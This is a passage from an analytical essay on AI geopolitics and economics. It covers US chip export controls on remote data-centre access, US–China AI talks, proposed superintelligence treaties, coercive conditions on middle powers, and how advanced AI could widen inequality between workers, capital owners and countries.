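Chip export rules can exclude a country without any agreement. Their effect on third countries grew after the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but could apparently still rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS is the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security,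 which runs export controls.

BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November to stop this kind of remote use, and it took effect four days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or about 19 other places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

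Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, rents 600 H100s to a Chinese company, which is below the limit. If it later rents the company another 200, it exceeds the limit and needs American permission, even if the chips arrived years ago. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers such changes of use after export and access through an intermediary. The data centre must also find out who ultimately owns its customers, because an exporter must treat missing information as a warning sign.

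Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the US says present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exemption may be reasonable for security, since the US can regulate its own companies more easily. But it gives American data centre operators an advantage over local ones, and could leave the five countries more dependent on foreign operators.

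The list only partly matches the two blocs. JNS's *Does China's world AI coalition change the global order?* names Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil as members of WAICO. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration as a trusted partner of the United States on the same day that BIS announced the rule, which still treats it as suspect.

Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. The US may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. Foreign governments and companies can submit objections to BIS until 19 January, but the rule already applies to them.

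Lawyers question parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS now maintains that renting the chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. So a Malaysian operator that relied on the earlier advice could be told it had been breaking American law for three years.

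The November rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US never enforced and which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip exports. Most countries now face no general ranking. But BIS can add destinations to the list of five, so a government planning a large data centre cannot be sure that its companies will still be free to buy chips when it is finished.

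China restricts exports too. JNS reports that China controls about 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of refining, and that in January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of rare earths with both civilian and military uses. The ban came after Japan's prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. A country that relied only on Chinese supplies would be no safer from this kind of pressure than one that relied only on American chips.

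### Talks between the two leaders

The US and China also negotiate with each other directly. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 (Fortune, *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs*, 2026). In September, Axios reported that the two governments would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met again in Shenzhen in November.

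According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

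Other countries could benefit a great deal from these talks. A warning that stopped an AI accident from becoming a war would protect Malawi as well as the US. Two governments can also agree faster than 190, which matters when AI changes every few months. But the excluded countries cannot check or enforce an unwritten agreement, and they would have no vote if the "guardrails" later included limits on what they could buy or build.

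### How proposed treaties treat outsiders

Proposals for binding agreements are more explicit about outsiders. Under Intelsat for AGI, the plan for a US-led joint project, a country no longer in good standing would lose the right to trade in AI products, along with its cheap access and free shares.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement, in which the US and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can make it safe, which could take decades. The agreement would restrict training and some research but let people keep using existing AI.

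Its limits apply to the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. They would need approval and be monitored between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and training above that would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them.

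The training limits would also apply to the US and China, but those two would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the council might later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but they want to keep it small so that the coalition can change the rules quickly, for example if better methods make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computation.

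No country could safely stay outside such an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join could face economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of their AI projects.

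The danger for outsiders here is that they cannot refuse. How much they would lose depends on their current AI capabilities. Malawi would give up frontier training it could not have done anyway and gain protection from a risk other countries are creating. France would have to stop Mistral from training models larger than the limit. Keeping access to existing AI also helps most where people already have it. A decades-long halt could preserve today's gap between rich and poor countries unless the coalition used its promised infrastructure to close it.

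Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Many governments might agree to two-country leadership if they believed the risk was that high, but a government that thought the risk was tiny would see the plan as a way for the two superpowers to protect their lead.

### When a condition becomes coercion

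Security is a strong reason to exclude some countries or attach conditions to what they receive. Owners of chips can resell them or rent them out, and anyone with a model's weights can copy them. If 20 countries share frontier technology and one lets it leak, the precautions of the other 19 achieve little. Restrictions on a careless country can therefore protect everyone, including its own people.

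Critics reply that conditions tend to grow beyond what safety requires. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in July 2025 that the US should offer AI infrastructure to countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya in return for "narrow but meaningful commitments". These included security standards for data centres, but also support for American export controls and the removal of Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems.

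Carnegie saw the resulting dependence as an advantage. It noted that the US could limit cloud access when necessary, and that countries would find it expensive to switch suppliers. It also wanted the offer to include real benefits in health and education, so that countries had good reasons to accept. But once a country has built its hospitals around the service, the supplier can add conditions that the country would have rejected at the start.

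In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested telling an offer from a threat by comparing what happens if somebody refuses with what would have happened in the normal course of events. Suppose a country buys $500 million of American chips a year. If the US proposes a $100 million discount in return for better security, the country can refuse and still buy chips at the old price, so this is an offer. If the US says it will sell no more chips unless the country leaves WAICO, a refusal means losing chips the country could otherwise have bought, so this is a threat.

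Some threats are justified, so a second question is whether the condition addresses a danger from the technology itself. The two questions lead to different conclusions about the cases in this debate.

| Proposal | Does refusing leave the country worse off than before? | Does the condition address a danger from the technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics platform for Panama | No | Partly, since better tracking could help catch chip smugglers |
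| US cloud services in return for removing Chinese equipment | No at first, but yes once the country depends on them | Yes, if the equipment is in sensitive systems |
| Licences for Malaysian chip buyers | Yes, they could buy without a licence before | Yes, barred companies could get the chips or rent them |
| Leave WAICO or lose Pax Silica | Yes, for a country already in both | Only if WAICO membership makes leaks more likely |
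| Sanctions for training towards superintelligence | Yes | Yes, if such AI could escape human control |

The US could object that nobody ever had a right to its chips, so refusing to sell them takes nothing away. Companies that built data centres in Malaysia on the assumption that they could buy chips would disagree. Nozick's test doesn't settle what counts as the normal course of events, and a state with a near-monopoly can change it by withholding sales for long enough. The second question is therefore often more useful in practice. A government facing a restriction can ask for evidence of the danger and for a way to get the restriction lifted if it fixes the problem.

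By this standard, the demand to leave WAICO is the hardest to defend. The US could instead require Kazakhstan to keep American chips away from barred companies, and inspect its data centres to check that it does. This would address the risk of leaks without telling Kazakhstan which organisations to join. According to Reuters, however, the US hopes the choice set out in the draft letter will deny China the resources it needs to build the most advanced AI. Anyone who thinks that goal is vital might accept some coercion to achieve it, but should not describe the coercion to Kazakhstan as an ordinary offer.

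### What middle powers can do

Kazakhstan tries to get what it can from both sides. Saudi Arabia does something similar without joining both organisations. Its company Humain launched a platform in September that runs on a Chinese open model, while the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Daily Sabah argues that countries do not have to choose one side for everything, because they can rely on different partners for minerals, chips, models and rules. This works as long as both superpowers tolerate it, but the United States has started to object.

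**Pooling resources** would make middle powers less dependent on that tolerance. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the US or China on its own, but that together they can keep real choices over technology. They could share data centres, as in the Oxford-led blueprint for a multinational project, or negotiate as a group when they buy chips. A supplier can't ignore ten customers who might all go elsewhere as easily as it can ignore one small customer.

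Sharing hardware would not free them from American rules, however, and could make those rules stricter for them. The November rule counts linked data centres as one. Ten countries could each rent 100 H100s to the same Chinese company from separate sites and stay far below the limit of about 750, but linking the sites into a shared system would bring the total to 1,000, which exceeds it. The partners would have to agree on which customers to accept before they connected their machines.

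Middle powers also have different interests. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think Britain and Germany may need to align with the US to get data centres and chips. Indonesia wants to belong to both blocs and choose the best system. A group that included all three might agree on joint research, but would struggle to act together if the US threatened only one of them.

Countries with minerals or cheap power can bargain with these scarce inputs. Indonesia has nickel and copper, and Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres. In November 2025 the Trump administration presented a project to mine tungsten in Kazakhstan, which would reduce American dependence on China. China produced about 82% of the world's tungsten in 2024. Two US government lenders expressed interest in providing up to $1.6 billion.

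A year later both lenders had dropped the plan, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wolframmine in Kasachstan*. They reportedly doubted that the mine would be profitable and worried about geopolitical risks in Kazakhstan. It isn't clear that WAICO influenced their decision, and their expressions of interest had never been binding. But the episode shows that a mineral deposit can be a weak bargaining tool before there is a mine. The company doesn't expect to finish its feasibility study until 2027, so Kazakhstan has no tungsten from the project to withhold today.

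Countries with working mines are in a stronger position, though ore alone may not be enough. If China refines 90% of the world's rare earths, mining countries may have to send their ore there, and the US may still depend on China for the finished material. Mining countries would gain more leverage by building refineries, but that takes money and time. They could ask for chips or training in return for supplies while buyers are still looking for alternatives.

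**Relying on open models** is the cheapest option for countries that mainly want to use AI without the risk of a foreign company cutting them off. It appeals even to close American allies. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan to keep using cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk purposes. Open models also come from outside China. In October, France's Mistral released one that outperforms some advanced Chinese models.

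A country that downloads a large open model still needs many chips to run it for its whole population. The model can also carry its developer's political biases. Carnegie warns that censorship can affect downloadable Chinese models as well as those that run on Chinese servers. A ministry could test for such biases and retrain the model, but it would need skilled staff.

The supply of new open models is not guaranteed either. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it did, the copies that countries already had would fall behind newer systems unless Mistral or another developer kept publishing its weights.

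## Inequality when AI is aligned but unevenly held

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten each own an AI that can do any job and always does what its owner intends. None of the AIs deceives anyone or causes an accident. Whether the other 990 people are better off depends on what the owners ask their AIs to do, what they sell, what they still buy from their neighbours, and who can tax them.

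If one owner asks for a malaria drug and sells it for a dollar, everybody gains. If all ten sell bread, competition will push its price down towards the cost of flour and electricity. But the town's bakers will lose their income, and people who earn nothing gain little from cheaper bread. The 990 people without AIs could ignore them and go on trading with each other. That protects them only if they never depended on selling to the ten owners, and if they keep the land and electricity they need. If the owners outbid them for farmland and cover it with solar panels, the 990 could end up poorer than before, even though nobody meant to harm them.

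AI that is aligned with its owner therefore doesn't necessarily benefit everyone. The same gap can open between countries, whether or not blocs and export rules exclude some of them. Wages, trade and taxes could all widen it, while cheaper goods would help narrow it.

### Income moves from labour to capital

National income goes either to workers, as wages, or to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, land and companies). In rich countries, the owners have historically received 20% to 40% of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, explains why that share has been fairly stable and why AI could change it.

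The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely without strong redistribution. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, think he was wrong about the past because tools have needed workers to use them. A carpenter gets little use from a third hammer, so when rich people accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each carpenter earns more. This limits how far accumulation alone can increase inequality. Robots that could do every job would remove this limit because they wouldn't need workers to use them. The millionth robot could be nearly as useful as the first, and almost all income would eventually go to the robots' owners.

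Income would then be about as unequal as capital ownership, which is far more concentrated than income is today. The table compares the two on the Gini scale, where 1 means one person has everything.

| What is measured | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of shares in public companies | Above 0.9 |

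If all kinds of capital became equally productive, American income inequality would rise to about 0.75. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which can't be used in robot factories. Shares should gain much more than housing, but 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

The gap could keep growing after that. Rich people tend to save more and earn better returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that small savers cannot buy into. If one family earns 20% a year and another earns 15%, and both reinvest everything, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's grows 3.6-fold in 30 years.

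Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. Workers' share vanishes only if machines can perfectly replace people at every task, or if capital keeps outgrowing wages forever. The second condition is hard to meet because fast progress also makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top of that, every new machine must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Once returns fall below that, capital stops accumulating, perhaps when it receives 70% or 80% of income.

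This is a good reason to doubt that workers will end up with nothing, but it is less reassuring about inequality. Even a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 30% would be an enormous change.

People may also want other people to do some of the work. In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment on how much people would pay for an art print. When only one copy existed, they would pay much more for a human artist's print than for one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human artist's print, but the same amount as before for the AI print. A doctor whose software does all the paperwork might similarly earn a good living by explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient.

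Trammell doubts that this will protect labour's share. He suggests that a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have expected automation to satisfy everyone's demand for horses, yogurt and yurts, leaving people to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Imas replies that economists lack the data on consumer demand to settle the question.

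Workers can lose a great deal well before the economy reaches any of these end points. Telephone companies automated operators' jobs between 1920 and 1940, and Imas notes that most operators found other work at lower pay. Irwin and colleagues point to the first industrial revolution, when real wages stagnated from 1790 to 1830, most of a working life, while output per worker rose rapidly.

### Poor countries lose the advantage of cheap labour

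For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The poorest countries' main unused resource was labour, which they could make much more productive by importing machines and methods already developed elsewhere. If machines no longer need workers, poor countries can't catch up this way. Trammell and Patel expect that countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

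Some countries could even become poorer in absolute terms, as Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show with a simple model. A poor country exports labour-intensive goods such as textiles, and rich countries combine them with capital. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which raises α.

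Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker rises from 1.32 to 1.41, a gain of 7%. But labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, so pay per worker falls from 0.79 to 0.71, a loss of 11%. A country that owns no capital and lives by sewing shirts would therefore be 11% poorer, even though world output had risen. With ten units of capital per worker, the same technology would raise pay by about 5%, because the extra output would more than make up for labour's smaller share.

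Higher returns should lead owners to build more capital over time, which in this model eventually raises wages above their old level. But Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers may never recover if something else, such as land or minerals, is scarce, because its owners could take the gains. Even a temporary fall could be disastrous for people who live close to subsistence.

Exporters of raw materials face a similar risk if AI helps the world use less of what they sell. The evidence is mixed. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce overall demand for energy and natural resources, but American companies are now building data centres in the Gulf states because energy is plentiful there. In any case, resources are unlikely to make up for lost wages. They account for only about 5% of world income, so the poorest countries would remain poor for a long time even if they owned every mine and oil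 well. Foreigners also own much of these countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

The outcome will vary between countries. China, which has already moved beyond cheap labour, may be one of the winners. Other countries could skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, which Imas says is far more common there than in Germany.

### Profits and taxes go to the host state

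An AI model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so one company can serve customers all over the world. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this could create "superstar countries" that collect most of the profits from AI.

Suppose an insurer in Nairobi pays local clerks $10 million a year and replaces them with an American AI service that costs $2 million. The insurer gains $8 million a year and may pass some of it on to customers. The clerks lose $10 million. Kenya as a whole is worse off unless the clerks earn at least $2 million a year in other work. The Kenyan government loses the clerks' income tax but can tax the insurer's higher profit. The US government can tax the AI company's profit.

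If the clerks, the insurer and the AI company were all in one country, its government could tax the winners and compensate the clerks. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that no system exists for doing this across borders, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

The host state may struggle to collect the money too. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after nearly a decade. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year. A 2010 American law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax led Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy. Large countries can still put pressure on tax havens this way, but a tax haven full of robot factories might grow too powerful to threaten.

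### Cheaper goods and medicines reach everyone

Lower prices can help people who own no capital and work for no AI company. If a worker's pay falls from $600 a year to $540 but the food and medicine they buy each year cost $100 less, the worker is better off. New products can help even more, because a drug for a previously untreatable disease is worth far more to a patient than a discount on an existing drug.

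How much users gain from AI depends on who can charge for it. Imas contrasts electricity with social media. Both reached nearly everyone, but most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and businesses that used it, while social media platforms kept most of the profits. If several companies offer similar models, AI is more likely to resemble electricity. If one company stays far ahead, it can charge a drug maker or a farmer most of what its model is worth to them.

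Some prices could rise. AI cannot make more beachfront, and in a very unequal society the rich might bid up the price of land or human attention. Lower prices also do little for someone with no income.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explores how growth alone might give a country a decisive strategic advantage, though he calls his conclusions tentative. Today a country that doubles its output cannot use the money to double its workforce, but with AGI and capable robots it could. It could spend the extra output on more artificial workers, who would produce more output, so a bigger economy would grow faster.

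Davidson represents this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k measures how strongly size increases growth. The growth rate at any time is k multiplied by current output. Suppose k is 0.01, country A starts with an output of 2 and country B with an output of 1. A initially grows at 2% a year and B at 1%.

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | Ratio |
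|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, A would stay twice as large as B. Here, A's lead makes it grow faster, which widens the lead. In year 50 the formula gives A infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much. Irwin and colleagues cite a White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world GDP range from 1% to 45%. Davidson's scenario requires output to double at least every couple of years, so even the top of that range is far too low.

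Trade weakens the argument because a country that trades can draw on its partners' inputs, so its growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If it had an output of 1 and everyone else traded as a single bloc with an output of 3, the same formula would put US output at 1.4 after 30 years and the bloc's at 30. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output.

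Davidson thinks the US could reach that level because of its lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and says a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US share is already about a quarter, so it cannot grow eightfold, and the comparison presumably concerns the ratio of one country's output to the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be 73%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

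No country makes everything it needs. If the US suddenly stopped trading, it might have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third. If the US had 60% of world output before the break, it would still have 60% afterwards. Its economy would recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, but in nearly three years under Davidson's own formula, in which a smaller economy grows more slowly. A gradual separation would cost less, and threatening one might let the US demand better terms of trade.

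The objection Davidson finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of technology by trade, copying or theft. Others can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own. Japan and China grew quickly this way in the 20th century. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to imitate just by announcing it and publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. Customers can use a model's answers to train their own models, and engineers can take apart any robot they buy.

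American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so AI companies could earn a great deal by helping, say, German firms build robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. To increase the US share of the world economy later, the US government would have to block these sales and make the country poorer in the short run.

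Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule against it. Davidson doubts that this fear would be enough to prevent such blocs, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc of democracies together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off.

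Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a US-led bloc that extends today's export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that seized power in the US might also attempt it. He leaves out military responses, including the nuclear deterrence that could still protect some smaller economies.

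Critics reply that a short lead might be enough without any such effort. Engineers need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster than people do now, six months would bring 50 years of progress at today's pace, and each robot would be obsolete long before rivals finished copying it. Spies would also find less to steal if AI systems, rather than thousands of employees, held most of the secrets.

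This reply is strongest if the followers have only human engineers. With somewhat older AI, or a leading model rented from one of several competing American companies, they could copy much faster too. The leader would also need physical goods, and a supplier like ASML could refuse a poor offer and wait for a rival to catch up. Much therefore depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly robots can build more robots. A lead of a few months, like the one the best proprietary models have over the best open-weight models today, would matter much more if progress were 100 times faster.

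A single company would find it harder. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of robots and factories would have to double that capital every month for nine months, to $512 trillion, to overtake everyone else. He originally expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI. He has since said that faster doubling looks more plausible if AI software first improves far beyond AGI, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world.

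### Unclaimed resources in space

Davidson separately argues that a country could outgrow the others by capturing resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could have an economy vastly larger than all the others combined.

If every country claimed space in proportion to its output, the race for space would not increase anyone's share of the world economy, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the US briefly produced 90% of world output because it had better technology. Other countries would eventually catch up by learning the same techniques. But if the US had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy in the meantime, they would have only the remaining 10% to use those techniques with.

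Space would also increase the leader's share if the first country to arrive could take almost all of its resources. A country with 60% of world output could then claim more than 90% of the resources in space, for example. Davidson thinks this is plausible but uncertain. Other countries would have a strong reason to prevent it while they still could. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation of space, but it has no enforcement body that could stop a much stronger state.

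### Would markets spread the benefits unaided?

Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit-sharing may prove redundant. Besides falling prices and free models, they point to more efficient computing hardware, and they note that people don't need to build a model to benefit from one.

Their estimates from January 2025 put the cost of moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its API, a million tokens in and a million out each month, at $18. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. At a tenth of the price, the same use would cost an Ethiopian 1.7% of average income. This is well below the cost of a basic mobile data plan in the median least developed country, so paying for a connection would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the model.

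Cheaper models don't fix a lack of electricity, devices or digital skills. They may also leave a large gap between light and heavy users. Irwin and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in the availability, quality and number of AI agents. A shopkeeper with one agent and a trading firm with 100,000 both have access to AI, and a price cut helps the firm buy even more agents.

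Dennis and colleagues note that companies may keep their most capable models to themselves if that gives them an advantage. Claude Mythos 5, for example, went first to a select group after its suspension. A developer that can earn more by designing drugs with its best model than by renting it out has little reason to offer it to a university in Ghana. The price of older models is therefore weak evidence of who benefits from the newest ones.

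Markets are thus likely to spread ordinary AI tools without much help, but they are less reliable at spreading the newest systems and at reaching people who lack electricity or a phone. They also don't replace lost wages. If AI were cheaper, the insurer in Nairobi could replace its clerks sooner. An open-weight model would keep more of the savings in Kenya but would not give the clerks their jobs back.

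Patel hopes that AI becomes a commodity with many interchangeable suppliers, because users would then get most of the benefit. Trammell points out that if several companies are equally good, none has a lead that would let it slow down for safety without falling behind. He would accept a larger lead if the leading company's shares were widely held, since the profits would then spread even though the technology did not.

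### Richer, further behind and less powerful

People can gain from AI in absolute terms and still fall behind. Suppose workers earn $60 out of every $100 of income. AI then triples total income to $300, and the workers' share falls to 30%. Workers now earn $90, 50% more than before, while the owners' income has risen from $40 to $210. Similarly, Country B in the table is two thirds richer after 40 years, but its share of the two countries' combined output has fallen from 33% to 14%.

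Falling behind others may not matter much to someone who can now afford a doctor, but it matters more when people or countries compete for things such as land, weapons and influence over elections.

People can also lose political power without losing income. Workers can strike and taxpayers can bargain because employers and governments need them. Irwin and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil, which has less reason to care about its citizens. Their claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated. Those two countries better illustrate how citizens can receive substantial benefits but have little say in how they are governed.

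Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if human workers are no longer needed, as long as capital and other sources of "real power" stay widely distributed. They suggest that the ability to cause destruction could also give people a say. One reader of their essay objects that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten data centres, and that governments would have good reason to suppress a population that relied on such threats. Wide ownership of capital is therefore the more promising suggestion, provided that owners can still defend it through courts and elections.

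Countries could lose influence in the same way. If an AI leader no longer needs Indonesia's nickel, Malaysia's factories or India's customers, those countries have less to bargain with, even if their people live longer and buy more.

### What each sharing arrangement would change

| Mechanism | Arrangements that would change it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Income moves from labour to capital | Public funds that own shares, or a global tax on capital | Most public funds would benefit only their own citizens |
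| Cheap labour loses its value | Windfall payments, and help in building new industries | Payments could come late or stop |
| Profits and taxes go to the host state | Token taxes, or free shares for other countries | The host state can retaliate or change the law |
| Goods and medicines get cheaper | Lower API prices, open-weight models, internet and electricity | Lower prices do not replace lost income |
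| One country outgrows the rest | Transfers of weights, chips and know-how | The leader has the most reason to refuse |
| The leader claims space | An agreement on shares before anyone can take them | Others may be unable to enforce it later |

Of these, share ownership could start soonest. Trammell told Patel that, for countries outside the AI supply chain, he would prioritize buying a broad range of shares, through a national fund or by subsidizing citizens' purchases, while still investing in training in case AGI is a long way off. If returns rose to 30% a year, $100 would grow to about $1,380 in ten years. But investing $100 for each of Nigeria's roughly 230 million people would cost $23 billion upfront, and Nigeria would have to choose investments that track the gains from AI.

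Shares are also only as secure as the law that protects them. Zvi points out in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's scenario implicitly assumes that people remain the main owners of capital and that property claims will be respected indefinitely, at any scale. A Nigerian fund would depend on American courts to protect a stake that might one day be worth more than Nigeria's economy today.

A global tax on capital could reach far more money, but Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for it. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax means that only investments earning at least 10% before tax go ahead. Companies build fewer machines, workers produce less, and wages fall. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth but think it worthwhile if the aim is to limit inequality. Albrecht's argument is strong while most people live on wages, but it weakens as labour's share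 of income approaches zero. Countries might therefore do better to agree on such a tax early but raise the rate only as wages become less important.

These tools would have different effects on the clerks in Nairobi. A lower API price would help their former employer. Irwin and colleagues' token tax would raise nothing from the sale, because it exempts AI that one business sells to another. Free shares or windfall payments could support the clerks, but only if the money reached Kenya's government and the government passed it on.

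## What is owed to those left out

Free shares or windfall payments could support the clerks in Nairobi, but that does not show anyone has a duty to provide this support. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that the benefits of advanced technology belong to the whole world, so everyone is entitled to gain from it materially. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so some of the duties he defends would fall on his own employer.

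The claim covers people who did nothing to create the technology. It requires benefits they can actually use, so the opportunity to buy a product is not enough. It applies only to technologies that transform many areas of life and could do enormous good, and the two philosophers expect advanced AI to be one. The claim is *pro tanto*, which means it gives a real moral reason, but weightier reasons could override it.

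### The forceps and the seat belt

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in births that often killed them. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, even hiding them under drapery during use. Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, invented a similar instrument and published the details in 1723, and within a decade forceps were in ordinary medical use. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let every other carmaker copy it without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the US alone.

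The comparison with Volvo is a little unfair to the Chamberlens. Volvo made its money from cars, so it could give away its seat belt design and stay in business. The Chamberlens sold their skill at difficult births, and publishing their method would have taken away their main advantage. A company that sells access to a frontier model is in much the same position as the Chamberlens.

But the claim doesn't require AI companies to do what Volvo did. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors can deserve more than others, and they accept ordinary sales as long as the price doesn't keep people out. They reject exclusive benefit. The Chamberlens could therefore have sold forceps to other surgeons at a profit. If England had given them a 14-year monopoly in return for publishing the design, they might have done well, and doctors elsewhere would have had forceps most of a century earlier.

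In another way, the claim requires more than Volvo gave when it made its seat belt design free. Free model weights do nothing directly for the 2 billion people who are not online, just as the design did nothing for people without cars.

### Five arguments for universal benefit

**Human rights.** Everyone has a right to essentials such as food, health care and schooling. When a particular technology is the only way to provide them, as when only one drug can stop an epidemic, the need overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would extend this to cases where technology is merely the best feasible way, because foreign aid comes with conditions and institutional reform can take decades. They concede that most uses of AI are not yet the only way to provide an essential.

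One objection is that human rights bind states, not companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a state can't or won't act, the duty passes to whoever has the capacity to help. This fits the forceps well, since the Chamberlens had them and no government did. However, while the argument could get the Nairobi clerks a clinic and a school, it would give them no share of anyone's AI profits once they had the essentials. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this limit, though they expect the standard for a minimally decent life to rise as technology improves.

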